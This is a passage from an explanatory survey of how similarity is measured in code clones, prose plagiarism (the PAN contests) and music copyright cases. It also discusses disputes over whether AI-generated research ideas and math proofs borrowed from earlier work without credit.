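*Tree edit distance* is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings that turns one tree into another. TSED, a similarity score that Ebrahim and Joy tested, divides this distance by the number of nodes in the larger tree and subtracts the result from 1. The tax adds one node to the original's six, so the Type 3 version scores 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. The one-line version has five nodes in a single chain: function, return, call to `sum`, loop, condition. Turning the original into this version takes five edits: deleting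 both assignments and the old return, and inserting a new return and the call above the loop. It scores 1 − 5/6, or 0.17.

Comparing every pair of trees in a large collection this way would take too long. Deckard, an older detector, instead counts how often each kind of node occurs in a subtree and flags subtrees with nearly equal counts as possible clones. The counts don't depend on names, and adding one statement changes them only a little, so the method finds Type 1 and 2 clones and lightly edited Type 3 clones. It finds a Type 4 clone only if the two programs happen to have similar node counts.

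Tree methods handle reordered statements and added wrapper code poorly. Ebrahim and Joy found this weakness in TSED, which was also worse than JPlag at ranking plagiarized programs.

A *program dependence graph* records which statements affect which others. In the original function, an edge runs from `s = 0` to `s = s + p` because the addition uses that value. Another runs from the `if` test to the addition because the test determines whether the addition happens. Swapping two unrelated statements or inserting an unused variable doesn't change these edges. *From Bias To Improved Prompts* (Chen, Jiang and Ahmed, 2025) describes a detector called CCGraph that looks for approximate matches between such graphs. It also describes DeepSim, which encodes control and data flow as matrices for a neural network.

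Comparing dependence graphs therefore detects some Type 4 clones, such as a `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop. It misses the one-line version above because the addition happens inside Python's built-in `sum`, so the graph has no node for it.

Some scores mix these representations. RUBY compares dependence graphs when it can build them, syntax trees when it cannot, and edit distance between tokens when both fail, so two RUBY scores of 0.7 may measure different things. CodeBLEU, which researchers designed for grading generated code against a reference solution, is a weighted sum of four parts:

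CodeBLEU = α × (n-gram match) + β × (weighted n-gram match) + γ × (syntax match) + δ × (data-flow match)

CodeBLEU is a weighted average of four scores, usually with equal weights. The n-gram match is ordinary BLEU, the weighted n-gram match gives keywords more importance, the syntax match compares syntax trees, and the data-flow match compares which variables depend on which. If someone renames everything in a copied function, the syntax and data-flow scores stay at 1 while the n-gram scores fall. If both n-gram scores fall to 0.2, the total with equal weights is 0.6, which an independently written function full of common idioms can also reach, so reporting the four scores separately is more informative. On Java contest solutions from which researchers had removed shared template code, Ebrahim and Joy measured an AUC of 0.89 for the syntax score alone, 0.77 for the n-gram score, 0.70 for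 data flow and 0.84 for the combined score. CrystalBLEU, a variant of BLEU that drops the n-grams most common in a collection of code, got 0.89, and reached 0.94 once they also removed comments and import lines.

### Learned detectors

A neural network can also convert a piece of code into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that similar pieces get similar lists. A detector then compares the embeddings of two pieces, or a classifier trained on labeled pairs decides whether they are clones. In principle such a detector can find all four types of clone, since it doesn't depend on matching syntax, but results vary widely. CodeBERTScore, which matches the tokens of two programs by their embeddings, gave scores above 0.99 to both plagiarized and unrelated pairs in Ebrahim and Joy's tests, and it processes only the first 512 tokens.

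Reported results for trained classifiers are much better. They are usually given as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pairs that are clones) and recall (the true positive rate). Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, examined how much of this performance depends on the way the code is written. They tested 14 detectors on pairs in which they had rewritten one program using 51 kinds of edits, such as replacing 5 with 2 + 3, inserting branches that never run and converting one kind of loop into another. The edits preserve behavior, so every rewritten pair kept its correct label.

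Xu and colleagues tested trained clone detectors on modified code. Of the 25 combinations of detector and dataset that started with an F1 above 90%, 21 lost at least ten points. The F1 of CodeBERT, a widely used pretrained model, fell from 94% to 20% on solutions to Google Code Jam contest problems. Reordering statements barely lowered scores, while replacing code and adding redundant code lowered them a lot. DSFM, a tree-based detector, missed almost all of the clones after its recall fell from 95% to 4%. On a different dataset, ASTNN, also tree-based, flagged nearly 99% of the non-clones as clones.

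These detectors had learned features that correlate with being a clone in a particular dataset, and rewriting code without changing its behavior can add or remove those features. Anyone using such a detector on a model's output faces the same problem even when no one has deliberately disguised the code, since generated code may differ in style from the detector's training code.

### Language models as judges

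A language model can be asked whether two programs are clones without being trained on labeled pairs. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection*, Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) gave five models 700 clone pairs and 700 non-clone pairs of Java contest solutions. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.943. Xu and colleagues tested newer models on Code Jam solutions, and three of their four judges scored above 98%. After the rewriting, these three scored between 58% and 91%, so it affected them less than it did the trained classifiers.

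The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B, a small open model, had an F1 of 0.47 with one prompt and 0.93 with another. The prompts also define "clone" differently. One asks whether two programs solve identical problems, another asks for a similarity analysis and the clone type, and Chen and colleagues' starting prompt tells the model to answer yes if any part of the two snippets contains clones. A judge's "yes" is hard to interpret without its prompt, and none of these prompts asks whether one program was copied from the other.

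Inconsistent answers to a repeated question are a smaller problem for most models. When Zhu and colleagues asked the same question five times, o3-mini gave the same answer every time for more than 90% of pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer at least once for 40% or more.

### Running both programs

The most direct test for a Type 4 clone is to run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. Given the list 3, −1, 4, the original function and the one-line version both return 7. The Type 3 version returns 8.4, so this test would reject a function that someone obviously copied and then changed.

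Agreement on a few inputs is weak evidence that two programs behave the same. A function that adds up the whole list also returns 7 for the list 3, 4, and only an input with a negative number exposes the difference. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike, so testers can find differences but usually cannot rule them out. They also have to decide which differences count. For ten prices of 0.1, the loop returns 0.9999999999999999, while the built-in `sum` in recent versions of Python returns 1.0 because it corrects for rounding errors.

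Execution also requires complete programs. Xu and colleagues ran 383 Code Jam programs before and after rewriting, on 1,821 inputs in all, and found no difference in behavior. They could not run the Java methods in BigCloneBench, the most popular benchmark for clone detectors, because the methods lack the surrounding code they need. For the same reason, nobody could check the benchmark's labels by running its methods.

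### How BigCloneBench got its labels

BigCloneBench contains about 8.9 million pairs of Java methods recorded as true clones. Its builders chose 43 common tasks, such as copying a file or connecting to an FTP server, and searched 25,000 open-source projects for methods that might perform them. Human judges looked at one method at a time and decided whether it performed the task. A program then paired every accepted method with every other method accepted for the same task and recorded each pair as a clone. For file copying, 3,090 methods produced 4.77 million pairs.

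*A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) describes BigCloneBench as a benchmark of manually validated clones, but also mentions that the pairs were not inspected individually. This matters more because the instructions let judges accept methods for a task even if they also did unrelated work. For example, one accepted method uploads a file to an FTP server. It counts both as copying a file and as connecting to a server, so the benchmark pairs it with any method that copies a file for any reason.

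The pairs were then grouped by how much text they share. The "Weakly Type-3/Type-4" category contains the 95.3% of pairs that share less than half of their lines or tokens. Researchers have used it as the standard test of Type 4 detection.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul drew a random sample of 406 pairs from this category, covering all 43 tasks and excluding pairs that included one of the builders' own example functions. Each of them read every pair independently and judged whether a pair's two methods had the same main purpose. They agreed on 364 pairs, discussed the other 42, and accepted 27 of the 406 as clones. Ten of the 211 file-copying pairs were real clones. After weighting the tasks by size, they estimate that 93.9% of the pairs in the category are mislabeled, with a 95% confidence interval from 91.5% to 96.2%.

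The share of mislabeled pairs depends on the researchers' definition of a clone. Someone who counts two methods as clones whenever they share any task would find a lower share. The two researchers had also criticized the benchmark before, so they may have been inclined to reject doubtful pairs. The labels are still unreliable after allowing for both points. Counting all 42 disputed pairs as real clones leaves 84.4% mislabeled, and for 219 of the 779 methods in the sample, both researchers thought the method did not perform the task it was listed under. For example, two methods listed under transposing a matrix instead calculated distances between points and generated random graphs.

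### What the bad labels do to published scores

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul reviewed 179 papers that use BigCloneBench and judged that the mislabeling could weaken the claims of 128 of them, though they do not say that these papers are wrong. Many of the papers report F1 scores above 0.9, but a high score on the disputed pairs cannot show whether a detector recognizes code that behaves the same.

High scores on the benchmark are easy to get. A program that calls every labeled pair a clone gets an F1 of 0.984, because the benchmark has about 30 clone pairs for every non-clone pair. Balanced subsets remove that shortcut but leave others. In 2022, Yu and colleagues trained a simple linear model that looked only at whether two methods used the same identifier names, and it did about as well as the leading neural detectors. *Deep Learning-based Software Engineering* (2024) explains that the benchmark's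 semantic clone pairs usually share identifier names and its other pairs do not. When Yu and colleagues replaced the names with neutral ones, the F1 scores of three neural detectors fell by 16% to 27%.

Names can contribute much of the token overlap between two functions. The one-line version of the example function shares six of the original's 17 tokens, but it would share 12 if it used the names `total`, `prices` and `p`.

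Language-model judges score very poorly on BigCloneBench, and bad labels are probably a large part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues grouped pairs by token similarity. On contest solutions, o3-mini recognized at least 86% of the clones in every group, even the least similar. In the three least similar groups of BigCloneBench pairs, it recognized 0.7%, 2.1% and 9.3%. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the models' accuracy on contest code does not carry over to open-source software. But if about 94% of such pairs aren't clones, a perfect judge would accept only about 6% of them, close to o3-mini's rates. Mistral accepted roughly half of the pairs in the two least similar groups, and the study ranked it the best model on this benchmark.

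The criticism does not extend to Types 1 to 3. Pairs that differ only in layout, names and literal values are clones whatever the judges thought of their purpose, and pairs with a large overlap of text can count as Type 3 for that reason alone. BigCloneBench was designed to measure how many such clones a conventional tool finds, and Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul did not evaluate that use. Results for tools like SourcererCC on the first three types therefore stand, but BigCloneBench's Type 4 scores are unreliable.

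### Other benchmarks

Better labels come from having people check the pairs or from running the code. FEMPD has 1,342 pairs of Java methods that pass each other's tests and that three human judges confirmed as equivalent, plus 852 non-equivalent pairs. SemanticCloneBench has 4,000 hand-checked clone pairs from Stack Overflow answers but no non-clones, so it can measure recall but not false alarms. GPTCloneBench has 37,149 pairs that GPT-3 wrote and nine people checked. Ebrahim and Joy describe LoCaL, a set of 3,117 Python pairs that Dristi and Dwyer labeled by running both programs on many generated inputs. It includes pairs that look alike but behave differently, and pairs that look different but behave alike. CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU and CodeBERTScore all performed much worse on these pairs.

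Programming contests supply far larger collections. An automatic judge has already tested every accepted solution, so two solutions to one problem agree at least on the tests. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul compared pairs from several contest collections using an embedding model made for code, and the AUC was at least 0.99 on each, against 0.75 on BigCloneBench. This suggests the labels are reliable, but the task is also easy, since the non-clones are solutions to unrelated problems. A harder and more useful test would use programs that closely resemble each other but do different things. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul recommend contest data for large tests and FEMPD or GPTCloneBench for small ones, but add that nobody has examined any of these sets as thoroughly as BigCloneBench.

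### Clones that nobody copied

A developer who fixes a bug in one function wants to find every other function with the same bug, whether it was copied or written from scratch. Clone detection developed around this kind of maintenance work, although people also use it to find license violations and plagiarism. Its definitions can therefore include code that was not copied. In 1993, Carter and colleagues, who proposed the original four clone types, described a Type 4 clone as a functionally identical one whose author may not have known that the other function existed.

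Benchmarks for detecting code clones can count independently written programs as clones. OpenJudge, a collection of student programs in C, has 104 questions with 500 correct solutions each, and *What You See is What it Means!* (2020) notes that researchers treat all solutions to a question as clones of each other. That makes about 13 million clone pairs, most of them presumably written by students who never saw each other's work. A detector with a perfect score on OpenJudge would flag every one of these pairs, so if it were used to test for copying, most of those flags would probably be false positives.

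Detectors that look only at syntax have a milder version of this problem, and it is worst where a task allows few answers. One of Ebrahim and Joy's datasets covers seven introductory programming tasks and includes solutions that people wrote independently. JPlag's AUC on it was 0.56, barely better than guessing. On the contest programs it was 0.78, and it rose to 0.93 after researchers removed a common source, the template code that many contestants paste into every solution. (The people who labeled the contest set had used JPlag to find candidates, which may flatter it.)

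Researchers already use these tools on generated code. For example, *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* scores language model output with JPlag and Dolos. Comparing independent human solutions to the same task would show how often code gets a matching score without being copied.

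## Plagiarism detectors tested on documents of known origin

A plagiarism checker for prose usually has to find the document the writer may have copied. It cuts the suspicious document into pieces and searches a large collection for documents that share rare words, fingerprints or meaning with those pieces. It then compares the suspicious document with each candidate, passage by passage, and marks the pairs that match. Neighboring matches often belong to one copied passage, so the checker merges them. It drops matches too short to matter and reports how much of the document the remaining matches cover.

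Turnitin, a commercial checker, compares each submission with current and archived web pages, periodicals and other students' papers. In its help pages, Turnitin calls the percentage it reports a similarity score, not a plagiarism score, and states that there is no single acceptable value. A 2,000-word essay with a properly quoted passage of 300 words can score 15%, one with a plagiarized paragraph of 60 words scores 3%, and one translated in full from another language may score 0%. To estimate the probability of plagiarism from a score, one would need to know how often honest and copied essays reach that score and what share of essays are copied.

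### PAN and its score

Measuring a plagiarism detector's error rate requires documents whose sources are known. The organizers of PAN, a workshop series on digital text forensics, create such documents by inserting copied passages into text. They run participants' software on a private test set. They held plagiarism detection contests from 2009 to 2015 and revived them in 2025.

PAN's score, plagdet, combines precision, recall and fragmentation. Precision and recall work as they do for clone detectors, but they count characters of text instead of pairs of programs. Granularity is the average number of separate detections for each planted passage that the detector found, so it is 1 if the detector reports each passage once. The formula is

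plagdet = F1 / log2(1 + granularity)

Suppose the organizers plant a passage of 1,000 characters, and a detector flags 800 of them plus 200 characters outside the passage. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. If the detector reports one continuous passage, plagdet is also 0.8. If it reports the same characters as three fragments, plagdet divides F1 by log2(4), or 2, and drops to 0.4. A low plagdet can therefore come from fragmented reports as well as from missed copies or wrongly flagged text, so precision, recall and granularity are worth reading separately.

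### Passages reworded by language models

In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) describe building the new data from scientific papers on arXiv. They paired each of 100,000 papers with the paper most similar to it. In three quarters of the pairs, they had a language model reword paragraphs from the first paper, then used these to replace between a fifth and all of the second paper's paragraphs. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Most prompts asked only for a paraphrase, but 30% asked for a sophisticated reformulation with as little token overlap as possible.

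In another 20% of the pairs, a model reworded some of the second paper's own paragraphs, so the text was machine-written but not copied. A program that merely recognizes machine-written prose would wrongly flag these "altered" papers. The last 5% of the pairs were unchanged. Excluding failures, 78,038 pairs remained.

The table gives results for the four teams that took part and two of the organizers' own systems. Each figure is an average over passages, regardless of their length.

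| System | Method | Recall | Precision | Plagdet, 2025 data | Plagdet, 2012 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq (organizers) | Embeddings of paragraphs | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| yukino | Averaged word vectors | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Not run |
| chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui | Several sentence similarity scores | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| foshan-university | Embeddings of sentences | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
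| jrluo | Shared words, then a trained classifier | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 2012 baseline (organizers) | Matching word sequences | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Word matching found only 5% of the planted text. Linq, the best system, found 83%, but more than half of the text it flagged had not been planted. Most entrants in PAN's 2014 contest had scored above 0.8, and Greiner-Petter and colleagues could not tell whether the new detectors scored lower because the task was harder or because the detectors were simpler.

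The altered papers show how often a detector might accuse an innocent author. Every participating system flagged altered paragraphs less often than planted ones, by up to 20%. But a baseline using Llama 3.3 embeddings flagged altered paragraphs about twice as often as planted ones. The organizers attribute this to having paired papers on similar topics, so many paragraphs in one paper resemble something in the other without any copying.

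None of the systems built for the 2025 data did well on the 2012 data, but they failed in different ways. Linq's F1 fell only from 0.58 to 0.43. Most of its drop in plagdet came from fragmentation, because it reported each copied passage about eight times. With its 2025 granularity, it would have scored about 0.39 instead of 0.14. Its low score partly reflects the organizers' decision to have it compare whole paragraphs, which suits the 2025 data but not the 2012 data. The Foshan team's system kept fragmentation low but missed nearly all of the copied text, with recall falling from 0.56 to 0.04. A detector's PAN score is therefore poor evidence of how it would do on other kinds of copying.

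### Same subject, different source

Detectors based on meaning have particular trouble with independent documents on the same subject. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, propose a score that uses a fixed language model. They measure how probable the model finds a suspicious document P, first alone and then with a candidate source S in the prompt:

log [ p(P given S) / p(P) ]

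This score resembles the ratio that defines derivation, except that S is added to the prompt instead of the training data. It measures how much S helps to predict P. Guo and colleagues warn that a shared topic, terminology or style can raise the score even if P's writer never saw S.

The best-performing version reached an F1 of 0.94 on 6,791 pairs from the PAN 2025 data and falsely flagged about 20% of the pairs that were not copies. The false positive rate was 39% for n-gram overlap, 66% for Linq, and 76% for BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by shared words and gives rare words more weight. N-gram overlap still had an F1 of 0.90 because 70% of the pairs were real copies and F1 does not count non-copies that a detector correctly leaves unflagged.

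A second test used pairs of news articles about the same event. BM25 flagged 71% of them as copies, a 4-gram measure flagged 32%, and the simple average of Guo and colleagues' score flagged 63%. They then trained a small classifier on the pattern of gains across each article's words, and it flagged only 2 of 1,600 pairs. This drop came more from the training than from the score's formula, and it might not carry over to other material. Nobody had checked whether any of the articles shared a source, and newspapers often reprint agency reports, so some of the flags may have been correct.

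### Why PAN moved to finding sources

*Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes two faults in the 2025 data: plagiarists do not normally insert paragraphs into somebody else's finished paper, and simple embeddings found the replaced paragraphs fairly easily. Exact passage boundaries also mean less once a model has thoroughly reworded the text. For 2026, the organizers chose to generate whole papers from one or more sources and ask participants to find those sources.

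*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which language models combined two to four related papers. A model merged the abstracts of two papers, shortened the result and wrote a full paper around it, then merged that paper with the next source in the same way. Participants had to find the sources of 200 such papers in a collection of 100,000.

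The main measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the true sources are at the top of the first ten results, in order of importance. BM25 scored 0.55, and Linq, the previous year's best system, scored 0.39. Technical vocabulary tends to survive rewording, which favors keyword search when the collection is large. Numbers tend to survive too, and a program that matched only numerical values found 17% of the sources within its first ten results. The winning team, JLP, scored 0.80 by searching for each sentence separately with both BM25 and embeddings, then combining the rankings. Its system found 85% of the sources within its first ten results and 96% within its first hundred.

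These figures would probably be lower in practice. The organizers used language models to select the 200 papers from 898 usable ones, favoring papers that kept recoverable traces of several sources. All 200 had sources in the collection, so the contest did not test whether a system would wrongly flag an honest author's paper. The organizers had originally planned to include authentic papers for which the right answer was that no source existed.

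The organizers also made 543 papers with a single prompt and no such selection. They left these out of the main ranking because they doubted that all of them contained enough traceable material to count as plagiarism. Even among the selected 200, one paper had no apparent connection to its sources. Its abstract covered digital health tools and mental well-being, while its two sources covered turning stories into video and a type of image-recognition network. No system found either source. Putting a paper in a model's prompt does not guarantee that the output derives from it, so even planted data can have wrong labels.

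### Experts looking for the source

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 researchers in natural language processing to presume plagiarism in 50 AI-written research documents and search for the sources of the copied ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them as new research proposals, using a published pipeline for generating ideas. Four were proposals that the pipeline's developers had showcased, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research.

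The experts rated similarity from 1, completely novel, to 5, a method that maps one-to-one onto one or two earlier papers. A 4 meant much of the method was a mixture of two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the alleged sources' authors to check. Eighteen of the 50 documents (36%) received a 4 or 5, and the source authors confirmed 12 (24% of the 50). Five of the confirmed cases were among the 14 showcased documents, and seven were among the 36 new proposals.

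One showcased proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched a 2023 paper on estimating how confident a language model is. Every part of its method appeared in the paper under a different name. For example, the proposal's "resonance graph" was the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". Earlier reviewers had judged the proposal's novelty and feasibility without noticing the match.

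Turnitin identified the source of none of the 12 confirmed documents. OpenScholar, a model-based tool that searches 45 million papers, listed the source for one. Gupta and Pruthi built a larger test by having GPT-4o disguise the contents of 480 papers as new proposals. GPT-4o and Claude each recognized the copy about 89% of the time when given both the proposal and its source. The rates fell to 69% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude when the models had to find the source through an academic search engine, and to 33% and 1% when they relied on memory alone. Turnitin and OpenScholar found no sources when tested on 36 proposals.

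Most of the difficulty is therefore in finding the source. But the 89% is hard to interpret because every proposal in this test was a copy, so a judge that always answered "copied" would have scored 100%. When Guo and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B to compare pairs of documents, it labeled nearly every unplagiarized pair as plagiarism.

The 24% figure could also be off in either direction. The experts were told to presume plagiarism, and in four cases source authors lowered the experts' scores by two points or more. But the experts also had limited time and may have missed sources. Gupta and Pruthi did not include proposals written by people, so their study cannot show whether human researchers would have plagiarized less. A confirmed match also does not show that Claude learned the idea in training, because the pipeline searches for relevant papers and uses them to generate ideas, so the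 source could have been in the prompt.

### Borrowed and rediscovered ideas

Language models can reproduce training text word for word. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, expects them also to reproduce ideas, proofs and research directions, reworded and without credit. A model may report that it searched for a result and did not find it, and the user then announces the result as new. Mossel calls this "automated plagiarism" and expects much of the recent literature to contain it.

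Going from text to ideas is an extrapolation, and Mossel's own argument about evidence weakens it. Mossel objects that claims of AI reasoning cannot be refuted because the training data are closed, but a claim that a model borrowed its idea is equally hard to refute without those data. To settle such cases, Mossel proposes that anyone who credits a discovery to an AI system should publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model and the full transcript of prompts and responses. Searching the data could still mislead, because an earlier version of an idea may be in the data without having influenced the output, and an output may combine several sources without closely resembling any of them.

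In August 2026 OpenAI published ten AI-generated mathematical results. Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that mathematicians traced key steps of two of them to earlier papers. The proof about packing spheres in high dimensions relies on an argument that Steven Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, and Miller considers this uncredited use plagiarism. The proof that some groups are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a certain way, combines ideas from two papers that Andreas Thom co-wrote in 2016 and 2019. Scholars are expected to cite earlier work once they know of it, even if they reached the result independently, so a missing citation can be a fault whether or not the model borrowed the idea.

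Dates offer better evidence of borrowing, as they did in the test on Wikipedia passages. *AInstein* (2025) gives models research problems from papers accepted at a machine-learning conference after their training cutoffs. Researchers often post drafts months before acceptance, however, so some of these papers may still be in the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a stricter approach of training a model only on historical text and then asking it about later events. Correct answers show that modern text has leaked into the training data.

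Gupta and Pruthi could have used dates to estimate how often their proposals matched other work by chance. They told the experts to consider only papers available by April 2024, when Claude's training data ended. Matches with later papers could not have come from training, so their frequency would have shown how often similar ideas arise independently. Research fields do converge, and *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that human-written papers from 2026 restated an earlier approach or research plan many times more often than a DeepSeek model's proposals did.

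The comparison also works only if the ideas are specific. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had GPT-4.1 propose astronomy questions as of different past dates, and checked whether one system's performance fell for dates after the model's training data ended in June 2024. Performance did not fall. At every date, later research took up between 92% and 98% of the system's questions, which were so broad that success did not depend on having read the later papers.

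Choices that the problem did not force, like the question marks in Codex's isEven function, are stronger evidence. Thom makes a similar argument about OpenAI's result on sofic groups. According to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), Thom noticed that OpenAI had a detailed command of methods that were neither the most obvious nor the most promising route to a solution. Thom and colleagues had discussed their work with ChatGPT before the announcement. The detailed command makes independent creation less likely, but it doesn't show whether the methods came from those conversations or from Thom's published papers. OpenAI acknowledged that the result relied heavily on the papers.

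Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, raised the same concern in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on closely related work and had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI began its attempt on September 1, after hearing rumors that other researchers had solved major problems, and its agents finished in about 88 hours. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the drafts and got no answer. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, reports that OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had accessed the mathematicians' private data, but initially could not rule out that de-identified usage data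 had helped improve its models. No public evidence shows that the drafts were in the training data, and only OpenAI has the records to check.

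## Melodic similarity compared with listeners and court decisions

Nobody outside OpenAI can check where its Navier–Stokes proof came from, but in a dispute over songs, anyone can listen to both, and in many cases a court has ruled on whether one infringes the other. Since 2009, researchers have tested measures of melodic similarity against these rulings. More recently, they have built related measures to check whether music models copy their training data.

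### From tune to sequence

A program can compare two melodies only after someone has turned them into sequences of symbols. In the key of C, the opening of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" is C C G G A A G. A singer who starts on a different note still sings the same tune, so researchers need a description that ignores the starting pitch. They can either transpose both melodies to the same key or record the intervals, the distances between successive notes in semitones (the smallest steps on a piano). The intervals in the "Twinkle" opening are 0, +7, 0, +2, 0 and −2.

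A researcher who compares intervals doesn't have to decide what key a melody is in. Intervals also work better when a copyist moves the second half of a tune up by a semitone, because this changes every note in that half but only one interval. However, changing a single note in the middle of a melody changes two intervals.

Neither description includes rhythm. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) record both pitch changes and rhythm in *Quantitative Analysis of Melodic Similarity in Music Copyright Infringement Cases*. They write the leap from C to G as U07, for "up seven semitones", and add 100 when the time between the two notes is one quarter note.

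All of these descriptions require a single line of notes, so someone has to decide which part of a recording is the melody. In *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (2023), Yuan, Cronin and colleagues usually transcribed the lead singer's part and took the top notes where the melody was harmonized.

### Percent melodic identity

Savage, Cronin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Music Copyright Infringement*, adapted a method that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. The program lines up two melodies, inserting gaps where one has extra notes, and counts the positions where the notes are identical. Percent melodic identity, or PMI, is

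PMI = 100 × ID / ((L1 + L2) / 2)

where ID is the number of identical notes and L1 and L2 are the lengths of the melodies. Here are the openings of "Twinkle, Twinkle" and "Baa, Baa, Black Sheep":

```
Twinkle:   C C G G A - - A G
Baa, Baa:  C C G G A B C A G
```

Seven notes match and the average length is eight, so the PMI is 87.5%. To find the alignment, the program adds points for identical notes and subtracts points for gaps. It finds the best alignment of the first few notes, then extends it one note at a time, without trying every possible arrangement.

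The score is high because both rhymes use versions of an 18th-century French tune, "Ah! vous dirai-je, maman", so the match is not evidence that either rhyme was copied from the other.

Edit distance also works on melodies. This pair is two insertions apart, or 0.22 after dividing by the length of the longer melody. If we compare intervals instead, the distance is three edits out of eight, or 0.38, because the inserted notes also change an interval beside them.

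Leaving out rhythm can produce the wrong alignment. In "Twinkle", the two notes of "little" last one beat each, while "Baa, Baa" fits the four notes of "have you any" into the same two beats, so the second A of "Twinkle" coincides with the C in "have you any". Lining the songs up by beat gives six identical notes and a PMI of 75%. Aligning them by pitch alone always pairs the second A of "Twinkle" with the second A of "Baa, Baa" instead.

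McBride and Fitch (2026), in *Contrasting statistical patterns in melodic and molecular evolution reveal distinctive constraints*, measured how common such errors are. They took 328 pairs of folk melodies that other researchers had aligned by computer and then corrected by hand using the rhythm, and tried to reproduce the corrected alignments from pitch alone. With the best scoring rule, the correct alignment was among the top-scoring ones for 74% of pairs, but it was the only top-scoring one in just 13% of those. For 17% of all pairs, no scoring rule put the correct alignment at the top. Because a pitch-only program favors pairing identical notes, it will tend to undercount the changes between two melodies.

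### Giving rare patterns more weight

PMI counts every matching note equally, although two songwriters are far more likely to independently write a common pattern than an unusual one. *Court decisions on music plagiarism and the predictive value of similarity algorithms* (Müllensiefen and Pendzich, 2009) cuts each melody into short runs of intervals and weights each run by its rarity in a collection of 14,063 pop songs. The weight is log(N/n), where N is the number of songs in the collection and n is the number that contain the run.

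In slides on the same study, Pendzich and Müllensiefen (2009) give the weights for "Twinkle, Twinkle". A repeated note followed by a leap of seven semitones gets 1.57, while a repeated note followed by a step down of two semitones gets 0.16. The shared patterns then go into a formula by the psychologist Amos Tversky:

similarity = S / (S + α × P + β × D)

S is the total weight of the patterns the melodies share, P is the weight of those found only in the plaintiff's song, and D is the weight of those found only in the defendant's. With α = 1 and β = 0, the score is the proportion of the plaintiff's melody, by weight, that recurs in the defendant's.

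The opening of "Twinkle, Twinkle" contains five different patterns of two intervals, with weights of 1.57, 1.36, 0.23, 0.28 and 0.16, which total 3.60. "Baa, Baa, Black Sheep" contains the first three, which total 3.16, so it scores 0.88. A melody consisting only of G G A A G contains the last three, which total 0.67, so it scores 0.19. Without weights, both melodies would score 0.6. The full method repeats this calculation for patterns of one to four intervals and averages the results.

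In *Singing from the same sheet*, Müllensiefen and Cason (2012) argue that the formula fits British copyright law. Courts there do not protect commonplace ideas, which corresponds to the formula's low weights for common patterns. In a case over the theme from *Chariots of Fire*, for example, the court called the disputed motif a musical commonplace and noted that the defendant had used it before the plaintiff's song existed. Courts also judge the importance of a copied part by its place in the plaintiff's work, which corresponds to setting β to zero.

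However, a pattern's rarity depends on the collection of melodies used to measure it. A pattern that is rare in pop songs since the 1950s might be common in hymns, and a songwriter could have learned it from them. Park and colleagues built their vocabulary of melodic patterns from more than 18,000 Dutch folk melodies and applied it to copyright cases that mostly involve pop songs.

### Scores against verdicts

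Müllensiefen and Pendzich argue that no fixed number of identical notes decides music cases, contrary to a widespread belief. They took 20 American cases about melody, seven won by the plaintiff and 13 by the defendant, and tested how well similarity scores separated the two groups. Later studies followed the same plan. The last column of the table shows how many verdicts one would match by always predicting the more common one.

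| Study | Measure | Cases | Verdicts matched | Always the more common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müllensiefen and Pendzich | Rarity-weighted patterns | 20 | 18 (90%) | 13 (65%) |
| Savage and colleagues | PMI | 20 | 16 (80%) | 13 (65%) |
| Yuan and colleagues | PMI | 40 | 30 (75%) | 22 (55%) |
| Yuan and colleagues | Musly, a measure of timbre and rhythm in audio | 40 | 27 (68%) | 22 (55%) |
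| Yuan and colleagues | Listeners' average similarity ratings | 40 | 33 (83%) | 22 (55%) |
| Park and colleagues | Weighted embeddings of melodic patterns | 17 | 16 (94%) | 9 (53%) |
| Park and colleagues | Weighted embeddings of melodic patterns | 39 | 31 (79%) | 21 (54%) |

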